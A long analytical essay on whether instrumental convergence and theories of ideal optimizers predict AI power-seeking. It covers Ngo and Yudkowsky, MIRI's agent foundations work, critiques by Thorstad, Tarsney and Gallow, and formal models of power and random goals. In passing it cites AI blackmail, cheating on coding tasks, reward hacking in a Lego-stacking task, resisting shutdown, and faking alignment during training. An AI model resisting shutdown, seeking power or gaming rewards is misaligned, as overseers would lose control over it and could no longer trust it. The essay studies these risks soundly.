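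Hanson suggests several ways to test abstractions. One can look for examples and check whether the abstract claims hold for them, or start with examples and see which abstractions fit. If an abstraction is supposed to have a symmetry, meaning that some change should make no difference, one can check whether that is true. One can also apply related abstractions to the same case and see whether the conclusions agree. He adds that there is no general method and that each field has its own tests.

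These tests are easy to apply to optimization. Stockfish is a powerful optimizer, but it does nothing to stop its user from closing the program. A defender of instrumental convergence would answer that Stockfish cannot foresee being switched off. That is reasonable, but it means the claim no longer covers all powerful optimizers.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization does badly on the symmetry test. If the possible outcomes of a chess game are a win, a draw and a loss, a program that wins has exerted log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of optimization. If the outcomes are all the games that random moves could produce, the same win may count as 10 bits or more, even though the program has done the same thing. The measure can be useful once people agree on how to count outcomes, but until then nobody can say how powerful an optimizer is, or whether it is powerful enough for the general claims to apply.

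Academic vetting has a poor record of its own. A commenter on Hanson's essay pointed out that respected scholars ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong. Catastrophe theory also spread through universities before many people had checked its social applications. The commenter argued that a closer connection to experiments and proofs would help more than academic approval.

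### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a related doubt about whether an exact theory of intelligence is possible, since intelligence may be more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists have precise equations for momentum and can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple formula for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits. The formula would have to cover nearly everything about the animal and its environment, because a trait like thick fur helps in the Arctic but is a burden in the desert.

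Ngo used the term "rationality realism" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum. People who hold this view tend to assume that there is an ideal way to make decisions, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they cause no obvious harm. Ngo was mainly worried about extrapolation, and did not claim that all such ideas were false. Treating people as having consistent beliefs and goals is useful in everyday life, but it is a rough description of a messy brain and might fail badly for something much more intelligent. Biologists learn little by imagining a perfectly fit organism that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring, and the idea of perfect rationality may be just as unhelpful.

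Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, thought the contrast between fitness and momentum was mistaken. Biologists have exact models of how natural selection changes a population, even though fitness is hard to measure, and even momentum lacks a clear definition in some situations in general relativity. She hoped for a theory of intelligence similar to computational complexity theory, which programmers can use to learn roughly how hard a problem is but not the best way to solve it. Designers might similarly use a theory of intelligence to learn which safety guarantees are possible. But algorithms often become more complicated as they improve, so a simple theory of weak reasoners might not extend to strong ones. For example, the fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices are much harder to describe than the ordinary one.

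Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was willing to accept that rationality is more like fitness, but he pointed out that fitness belongs to the theory of evolution, which biologists were right to want. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that such a theory would help engineers. Programmers can build search engines on top of logic gates because each layer is reliable enough for people working on the next to ignore it. A rougher theory supports only conclusions a few steps away from it. Doctors can use natural selection to explain why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but they have to study an antidepressant's effects on animals to learn how it works. Daniel Filan, also an AI researcher, answered that people had built governments on rough theories of liberty. Shah replied that those governments were still only one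 step away from the theory.

Shah's objection applies to instrumental convergence even if the basic idea is correct. If resources help with most goals, then an agent with a long-term goal has some reason to acquire them. But to conclude that a particular neural network will disempower humanity, one must also know what goals its training produced, how consistently it pursues them, and what it could do instead.

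Ngo was still pressing Yudkowsky for evidence in a long exchange in 2021, but he now holds something very close to the view he criticized. He thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more as they treat physics. The matrix example and Shah's argument about layers, however, do not depend on what Ngo believes.

### MIRI's attempt at a theory

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, made the most sustained attempt to develop an exact theory of rational agents. Its agent foundations programme began with an existing ideal of a reasoner that uses Bayesian probability to update its beliefs and expected utility to choose its actions. This reasoner gets its starting probabilities from Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. But a real agent has limited time to think and is part of the world it is thinking about.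 The researchers wanted to know how such an agent should divide a real situation into options and outcomes, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how anyone could specify human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them.

Yudkowsky called the broader approach "executable philosophy". He wanted answers within years or decades that were precise enough to use in writing programs.

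The programme's best-known result is about uncertainty in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot be 10 percent confident that a distant digit of pi is a 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that can assign such probabilities. It treats them as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements, and sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities become consistent over time, and the algorithm often learns patterns long before it can prove them, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

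Jessica Taylor, who worked on the programme, judged it a clear failure after MIRI closed its agent foundations team. She had thought it likely to fail since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive. In her view, the researchers made some progress, including logical induction, but did not come close to completing the theory. She considers two main explanations. The original philosophy may have been mostly right, and the mistake was thinking that a few talented mathematicians and computer scientists could finish it. Or it may have been mostly wrong, and researchers need a different starting point. She also mentions the writer David Chapman's view that no formal system can cover all good reasoning, because people need judgement to decide when and how to apply one.

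It is hard to tell which explanation is right. One reader of Taylor's assessment pointed out that about ten people had spent about ten years on a very difficult problem, while Yudkowsky was often too ill to manage them. Groups outside MIRI still do this kind of research. Ngo mentions in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that one of them, Resolution, was recruiting for it.

MIRI's failure to complete its theory of rationality is more of a problem for the claim that powerful optimizers act as if maximizing a utility function than for the claim that most agents have reasons to seek power. Omohundro expected AI systems to remove their inconsistencies whenever doing so took few enough resources, but predicting how many would remain in a system with limited computing power would require much of the theory that MIRI did not complete. The failure does not refute the claim about power, because we can see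 why a chess robot might avoid being switched off without a complete theory of rationality.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* more harshly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They have a clear interest in the book being wrong, but this does not make their arguments weaker.

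The book's central claim is that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very unlike human ones, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues agree that nobody should have to produce a hostile superintelligence to support this, but they think a theory of how training works should make predictions about existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a model seems friendly, it is because developers trained it to seem friendly, so its statements reveal little about its goals. The critics reply that one could dismiss any behaviour this way. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

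They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life. Training directly adjusts all the connections in a neural network, so they consider it more like human learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too.

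The book's online supplement does offer some evidence from real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues respond that humans also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so a theory of human drives fits better. They are right that Yudkowsky and Soares have not ruled out a simpler explanation, which is the fourth warning sign. But their own theory has the same weakness, because people can be kind, cruel, honest or murderous, so almost anything an AI does would fit it.

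Several readers defended arguments that do not rely on experiments. One observed that some dangerous behaviour, such as pretending to share its developers' goals during training, may appear only in systems capable enough to do it well. If so, failing to find it in weaker systems is not very reassuring. Another pointed out that an AI could be dangerous without alien preferences, because a superintelligent human with selfish ones would be dangerous too. The cookie example is also less convincing than it looks, because people have long experience of colleagues with cookies and none of superintelligent AI.

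If a theory's main predictions concern only systems that do not exist yet, its supporters should be less confident in it. The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against Yudkowsky and Soares's account of which preferences training produces. It is weaker against instrumental convergence. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that capable systems would resist being switched off, and researchers can now test this prediction by giving a model a goal and a reason to expect shutdown.

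## The view that optimization has deep laws, as heat and computation do

Defenders of a general theory of optimizers think a few abstractions apply to everything of a certain kind, whatever it is made of. Their favourite examples are thermodynamics and the theory of computation. They agree that many other sweeping abstractions explain very little. Yudkowsky, for example, complains about people who blame capitalism for everything wrong with the world and can stretch the idea to cover any case.

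A heat engine does work by letting heat flow from something hot to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that its efficiency has a limit that depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or something not yet invented. In modern terms the limit is 1 − *C*/*H*, where *C* and *H* are the cold and hot temperatures in kelvin, so an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 40 percent of the heat into work. If an engine could beat the limit, it could drive an ideal engine backwards, and together they would move heat from cold to hot without any outside work, which is impossible. A physicist can therefore reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in its design.

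### Planning as a constraint on capable minds

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether minds obey laws of this kind, in chat channels that MIRI set up. Ngo thought developers might build AI systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less like agents. For example, a neural network trained to prove theorems might far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals outside mathematics, because it would not have evolved, as humans did, in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded seeking power. Ngo also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but hardly behaved like an agent.

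Yudkowsky replied that such proposals underestimate the overlap between different abilities. A system trained to drive red cars very well will have some ability to drive blue ones. He thought that mathematics, science and taking over the world overlap similarly, because all involve searching for an action whose result will score highly by some standard. A mathematician looks for smaller theorems that lead to the one they want, and a scientist looks for an experiment that would distinguish between two hypotheses. A system that has learned to search well in one area may need few changes to do so in another.

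Ngo suggested that a mind might be just as likely to have a rough goal of obedience as a goal of producing some outcome. Yudkowsky replied in part by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A planner can work out that behaviour from the goal and a model of the situation, whereas a rulebook needs a separate rule for nearly every situation. Ngo accepted this point. This is probably the best argument for the view, since it applies to anything that must cope with circumstances its designers did not foresee.

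Yudkowsky also thinks that any mind that divides limited resources well among competing plans is roughly maximizing expected utility, even if it never thinks about numbers. He uses coherence arguments to show that minds that choose in other ways waste resources.

Most of the time, people don't calculate expected utilities, but Yudkowsky argues that human thinking gets results only to the extent that it resembles this kind of planning. People find food in very different places, so something in them must in effect be searching for movements that end in a meal. He compares those who think a messier mind escapes the theory to an inventor who thinks the laws of thermodynamics apply only to the idealized engines in textbooks.

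Unlike Carnot's limit, however, Yudkowsky's claim about minds has exceptions. He allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns, and said that his model of intelligence rules out "very very little". He thought someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. His claim was about what developers are likely to get first with methods similar to today's, so it is partly a claim about training, which no theorem about ideal agents can settle.

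### Ngo's request for predictions

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on September 14, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Deep theories usually have applications that nobody had in mind at first, and he wanted to see some for this theory.

Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme as evidence. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to survive on the savanna, and their descendants went to the moon. He took this to show that the pattern behind human planning is simple enough to work almost anywhere. Ngo said he wanted predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky answered that these are rare, because people have usually made the same predictions already for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy orgasms, and no other theory of the mind specifically does, but a sceptic can dismiss the prediction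 as common sense. Yudkowsky thought evolutionary psychology deserves credit anyway, because organisms might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills.

He did make one prediction about AI, that if developers train a large neural network until it can solve many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, so it didn't satisfy Ngo, who found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for future systems had so few for things people could already observe. Ngo worried about a common mistake, in which people greatly overestimate how much the known facts support a theory because it fits them elegantly.

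Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them end up relying on other theories without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it more worrying that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

Yudkowsky said he would love to have better evidence, and conceded that his case was weaker than the case against perpetual motion. If it were a matter of thermodynamics, he would say that the machine was impossible, and there would be no debate. Instead, he would keep saying what seemed likely while watching for surprises.

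In a later comment on the transcript, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was judging expected utility by the wrong standard. Astronomers found Neptune using Newton's theory of gravity, but nobody accepts arithmetic or probability theory because of a discovery like that. Yudkowsky saw these as tools for reasoning, to be judged by whether some part of the world is close enough to the abstraction for them to apply. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined outside a few artificial cases. Fluid dynamics isn't a theory of the economy just because money flows and markets can be turbulent. He wanted new predictions mainly because they help to distinguish a precise theory from an evocative metaphor.

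Yudkowsky is right that the mathematics of expected utility needs no experiments. But whether trained networks come close to maximizing expected utility is an empirical question, and he had little evidence on it beyond humans and evolution. Catastrophe theory had a similar problem, since nobody showed that governments change in ways that lower a potential function, as the theory assumed. Engineers can check Carnot's formula against a real engine by measuring two temperatures and the engine's efficiency, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure how closely a mind resembles an ideal planner.

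A sound argument can also turn out to be less relevant than expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky maintained that his 2008 argument about self-improving AI was still correct, and that progress from adding hardware had come sooner. Ngo replied that anyone who forecasts from such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state this assumption explicitly. The forecast that capable AI systems will be dangerous planners depends on the same assumption.

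*Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (Shimi, 2021) defends Yudkowsky's reluctance to make predictions. On this reading, deep knowledge is mostly knowledge of what cannot work, so it narrows the ideas worth considering. Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who was confident in general relativity before astronomers had tested its new predictions. There are so many possible theories that Einstein must already have eliminated nearly all of them, using principles about what physical laws are like. One reader pointed out that Einstein also spent more than a year on a mistaken approach, and abandoned it partly because his calculations did not fit the known motion of Mercury. Shimi accepted this but thought that the principles still accounted for most of the narrowing.

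Another reader complained that Yudkowsky kept telling people they could not understand until they had done exercises he was unable to specify, which amounts to "Trust me." Einstein, by contrast, published his reasoning so that other physicists could check it for mistakes. Shimi replied that Yudkowsky had been explaining himself for 13 years, and that people can test supposed deep knowledge by asking whether it is simple, whether known successful theories follow from it, and whether it rules out much when applied to new problems. This test is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it.

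### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's view, tried to give Ngo the kind of prediction he wanted. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into a substance B and back again, because either may be in short supply. If a cell does both at once, it burns energy and ends up where it started, like Omohundro's traveller circling between three cities. Biologists call this a futile cycle. Wentworth predicted that bacteria will suppress one of the two reactions, depending on which substance is more plentiful.

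Utility theory extends this to a whole network of reactions. Wentworth argued that, at any given time, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance so that the cell promotes no reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that turning A into B uses up energy worth *e*, and that turning B into A uses none. The cell will make B from A only if *v*(A) + *e* ≤ *v*(B), and will make A from B only if *v*(B) ≤ *v*(A). Both can be true only if *e* is zero or negative, so if energy has any value to the cell, it will not promote both reactions at once. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles that use up energy.

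This tests only whether the cell has consistent values, since it involves no probabilities. For expected utility, Wentworth sketched a further prediction that the value of stored resources such as fat to an organism should be an average of what they would be worth in the environments it might soon face, with consistent weights.

Other theories imply the same thing about futile cycles. Wentworth himself called his predictions quite trivial for anyone who understands the theory, because they amount to the claim that organisms do not waste resources, which biologists would expect from natural selection alone. Microbiologists also have models that calculate how a cell could grow as fast as possible. *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism*, published over a decade before Wentworth's comment, describes one in which futile cycles waste energy and reduce growth. Linear programming,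 the usual method for solving such models, assigns a value to every substance, and the best solution includes no optional reaction whose products are worth less than its inputs. A defender could answer that this is utility theory with growth as the utility, but then its success is evidence that selection favours growth, which nobody doubted.

Biologists had measured futile cycles in bacteria long before 2021, with mixed results. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* describes one cycle that the cells usually regulate tightly enough to lose very little energy. In another, waste rose as growth slowed, reaching 8.2 percent of all the ATP (the molecule that carries energy in cells) when the population took about 69 hours to double. Researchers have also found this second cycle in ordinary *E. coli* with very little glucose, where waste would be expected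 to matter most. In *Fluxome study of Pseudomonas fluorescens reveals major reorganisation of carbon flux*, a different bacterium took in more sugar than it needed and seemed to burn off some of the energy in a futile cycle.

Wentworth had allowed for exceptions. He expected that most would lead biologists to a useful function they had not yet understood, and said that an exception without one would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory". *Controlled burn*, a review of how bacteria spill energy, gives him some support, because it describes growing recognition that futile cycles help cells with signalling. But an exception can also be explained away without finding a useful function. The *Shewanella* modellers suspected futile cycles because the species seemed to need unusually large amounts of energy to grow, and suggested that it might not be adapted to oxygen-rich surroundings.

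When an engine seems too efficient, physicists similarly look for a hidden source of power. This is reasonable because the limit on efficiency has survived so many tests. Utility theory has no such record in biology, and someone can nearly always propose an undiscovered function or an unfamiliar environment, so Wentworth's prediction is a serious test only if biologists agree in advance on when to stop looking. Even a clear success would be weak evidence about AI, because natural selection has been refining bacteria for billions of years, and a few months of training may not make a neural network equally efficient.

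### Altair's comparison with computation

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, argues that agent foundations research doesn't currently need experiments. Agents are part of the real world, but what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it's made of, so Altair studies them mainly by trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair compares being asked about experiments to being asked for a soldered prototype.

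The main comparison is with Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936. Turing knew from experience what computing was like, and Altair doubts that an experiment would have helped with any of the difficulties in Turing's paper. Archimedes could not have done the same work, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the right concepts. But Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before Turing, could have done it without knowing anything about transistors. Researchers have also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone has built large quantum computers. In Altair's view, people today have as much experience of agents as Turing had of computing, but they lack an understanding of what they already know.

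Altair gives two reasons for not experimenting on AI. Sufficiently powerful agents don't exist yet, and they would by default be too dangerous to create just for an experiment. Existing models are safe enough to study, but Altair says they don't display the phenomenon in question.

Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to help people build better computers. Readers replied that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that the practical uses came later. Altair had not been very sure of the claim and welcomed the correction, which does not affect the point about experiments. A more important difference between Turing's work and research on agents is that Turing found the right definition of computation. Alonzo Church's definition looked quite unlike Turing's but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which was strong evidence that they had found something real.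 Altair admits that researchers still aren't sure which mathematical objects to use to describe agents. It is also unclear whether computation is a typical case or a lucky one.

The most serious objection came from a critic in the comments, who asked why a theory of agents that explains nothing about humans or language models should be expected to apply to the first dangerous AI systems. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents. Language models are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and anyone can run cheap experiments on them. The first dangerous systems will probably also be imperfect agents. Theorists could safely ignore humans and language models only if a sharp line separated dangerous systems from everything else, and the critic saw no reason to believe in one.

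Altair replied that avoiding experiments does not mean avoiding all contact with reality, and described worrying constantly about whether mathematical assumptions match it. After a little over three years of work there was still no theory to test, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more years. The aim is a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". This is a good answer to the charge that the theory will never be tested, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing models do not display the phenomenon. If the finished theory will apply to existing models, experiments on them could help researchers choose between definitions now.

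Another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects appear only at enormous energies. One researcher replied by citing their own prediction, apparently borne out, that language models would do reasonably well, without further training, on data that reflect Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. The researcher admitted that the connection to theories of agents is loose, and the result concerns how models learn, not what they pursue.

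### What would count against the view

If Yudkowsky is right, developers can't make a very capable system safe just by leaving out planning, because training on hard enough problems will produce it anyway. They would have to restrict the system to easier problems or find a reliable way to give it the right goals. The good behaviour of weaker models would also be less reassuring, since they might not yet have learned to plan well.

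Yudkowsky said he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if problems that he thought needed a search for high-scoring actions turned out not to need one. He and Ngo also agreed on a rough test for shallow learning, which is whether a system fails on an example slightly unlike its training data. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. But he conceded that Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, had already shown these two abilities to be very close.

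In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test on which they disagreed. Ngo asked about a future language model that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said it could do so by paraphrasing arguments from the internet and still be unable to do science. A model whose papers passed peer review would not have impressed him either, because he thought many published papers contribute nothing. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests. Yudkowsky did expect that systems trained by current methods without much general intelligence would probably be worse at science than even quite unintelligent people.

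Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they can do much more than paraphrase. The same models write software and carry out long tasks on computers, which fits Yudkowsky's example of the cars better than Ngo's idea of a mind that understands only mathematics. But developers trained them for all of these things, so their range doesn't show that learning one ability produced the others. Testing that would require training a system on a single demanding task and then measuring how quickly it learned to plan in other areas. Designing scientific experiments would be a fair choice of task, but theorem proving would not, since Yudkowsky made an exception for it. If a system became excellent at designing experiments and still learned to plan elsewhere no faster than an untrained one, that would be strong evidence against his claim about what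 these abilities have in common.

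## The view that convergence is real but predicts little

Even if very capable AI systems are planners, as Yudkowsky expects, it doesn't follow that they will try to take power from humanity. Several philosophers accept that certain means help with most goals, but think this supports much weaker predictions about what AI systems will do than the argument for AI risk requires.

### From useful means to catastrophe

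Thorstad separates three claims that are called instrumental convergence. Goal realization is the claim that certain means, such as money or survival, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue those means so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. The argument for AI risk depends on the last claim. Bostrom includes only the first two in his definition, and he treats goal pursuit as following from goal realization.

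Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the step from goal realization to goal pursuit needs a further premise about what else an agent values and what it would have to give up. Gallow makes the same point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) about becoming a billionaire. The money would be useful to him, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because he would rather keep the time it would take and might well fail.

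The step from convergence to catastrophe needs a premise about how far agents will go in pursuing their goals. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad doesn't think this is only because people expect to fail, since most find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

One reply is that power would cost a superintelligent agent much less than it costs us. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. Gallow is only partly right. His own reasons for not becoming a billionaire include the time it would take and the risk of failure, and a more capable agent would usually need less time and fail less often, whatever it wanted. But greater capability would not remove any objection the agent had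 to harming people.

People often argue that AI systems will lack objections to disempowering humanity because their goals will be misaligned, meaning undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad thinks misalignment alone doesn't show this, because a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. To disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of doing so, or care about something else enough to outweigh it.

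People who expect misalignment on this scale often point to badly chosen rewards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone several tumours so that it can test treatments. In a real case, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go. It learned to stand the red brick on its end and then let it fall.

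Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about how a model would act. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that a system can know what a concept like "harmlessness" means without being motivated by it. He does think such concepts are more likely to shape a system's motives if it learns them early in training.

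Thorstad argues that the main arguments for catastrophic goal pursuit fail, including the mathematical ones, though he does not try to prove that the claim is false. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing philosophical accounts of promotion do not support the conclusions about danger.

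### How Tarsney defines power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to prove as much of it as he can while assuming almost nothing about an agent's goals. His agents maximize expected utility and move through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy therefore gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. On his account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

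He gives several precise definitions of "wider". On the simplest, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A stricter definition requires the range to be wider in every direction, so that the agent can take any lottery the other position offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Extra money or computing power might have roughly this effect. Two further definitions allow relabeling the outcomes before comparing the ranges, so that power does not depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about.

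Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by giving it a random utility function. The probabilities must treat all outcomes alike and give every region of possible utilities some chance. He excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because they have no real goals. A ranking of positions is a weakly convergent goal if, for any two positions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

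On the simplest definition, power is strictly convergent, because the larger range still includes the agent's favourite lottery from the smaller one and, for some goals, includes a better one. On the "every direction" definition, power is absolutely convergent, because any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can improve at least slightly on its old favourite. Relabelling weakens these results. A random agent is still more likely to choose the position with the wider range if that range is wider in every direction, but otherwise it may be equally likely to choose either position.

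These results support some of the items on Bostrom's list. Survival should not narrow the range of lotteries available to an agent, because a dead agent has only one, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information does not narrow the range either, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less sure about resources, because few of them help with every goal.

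Gallow worries that results of this kind are too easy. If power means being able to pursue one's ends with no downside, then power is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles with no downside. Tarsney answers that his results also apply when power has a downside. An agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in every direction. However, the result doesn't establish how much risk the agent will accept, and for some goals it might be tiny.

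### Two seats on a committee

A more serious limitation is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's range of possibilities contains the other's. This example adapts one of Tarsney's proofs. Suppose a committee will build a park, a library or a car park on an empty site, and an agent can take one of two seats. The veto seat lets it rule out one project, leaving the other two equally likely. The campaign seat lets it raise one project's chances to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others.

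The holder of the veto seat can never raise a project's chance above 50 percent, and the holder of the campaign seat can never lower it below 20 percent, so neither seat is more powerful than the other on any of Tarsney's definitions. The table shows the highest expected utility that each of three agents with different goals could get from each seat.

| Goal | Utility of park, library, car park | Veto seat | Campaign seat |
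|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the car park | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Get the park | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Get the park, with the library as second best | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

The agent that wants only the park chooses the campaign seat, and the other two choose the veto seat. The third agent would choose the campaign seat instead if it valued the library at less than one-third. Someone who knows the seats but not the agents' goals cannot predict which seat an agent will choose.

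Tarsney proves that this problem is general and that no ranking of all possible positions is a convergent goal, even in the weak sense. Agents that are easy to please mainly want protection from a few bad outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want to raise the chances of a few good ones. Assuming more about the goals can yield a prediction. If the three utilities are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent takes the veto seat two times in three. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to prefer this assumption to the assumption that nearly all agents are hard to please.

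Suppose there is also a third seat, for a chair who decides alone. All three agents can get an expected utility of 1 from it. Tarsney calls this absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected utility maximizer would prefer another position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If failure would mean getting the car park, the agent that only wants the park would give up the campaign seat for any gamble with more than a 60 percent chance of becoming chair. The agent that only wants to avoid the car park would take no risk, because the veto seat already gives it everything it wants. Tarsney allows for such cases, and expects power to be less attractive when an agent's other prospects are very good or the downsides of seeking power are very large.

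The thesis therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for that much power and seeking power is often risky. How useful the thesis is depends partly on whether a single AI system could overtake everyone else, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008.

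An agent can have even absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having disempowered the others. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney's agents also care only about outcomes, so his results do not cover an agent that objects to the act of seizing power, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks. Tarsney suggests that an agent whose values we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. This is reasonable for random agents, but developers can try to train real ones to be averse to it.

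### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also studies a superintelligent agent with random desires, but he lets it care about every detail of how the world goes, including its own actions. He grants for the sake of argument that such an agent would have desires, and that they would be random unless someone designed them carefully. He then makes three assumptions about them. First, how much we expect the agent to like a world is the same for every possible world. Second, the agent is as likely to like a world more than we expect by a given amount as to like it less by the same amount. Third, learning how much it likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

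It follows that in any single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one act is acquiring resources and the other is dancing.

Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or a series of choices. By a bias he means only that the agent chooses one of *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*. One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average over them, and averages are less often extreme. When the agent's liking for each world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

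σ√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. An act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ, and an act with four equally likely results has half that. The more certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

This effect has a limit. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He proves that with *n* options, none has a probability below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For three options, that minimum is 25 percent, so none can have a probability above 50 percent. The bias may also work against some of Bostrom's predictions, since an agent that improves its own mind will find it harder to foresee its later choices.

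Another bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. It can keep its desires and choose *a*, keep them and choose *b*, or change them and choose *a*. The first and third options differ because the agent might enjoy or dislike the change itself. If its liking for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

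The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, and it can be large. Suppose an agent is shown ten prizes, one a day, and each day must either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next. If it has to take one eventually and cares only about which one it gets, it takes the first prize one time in ten.

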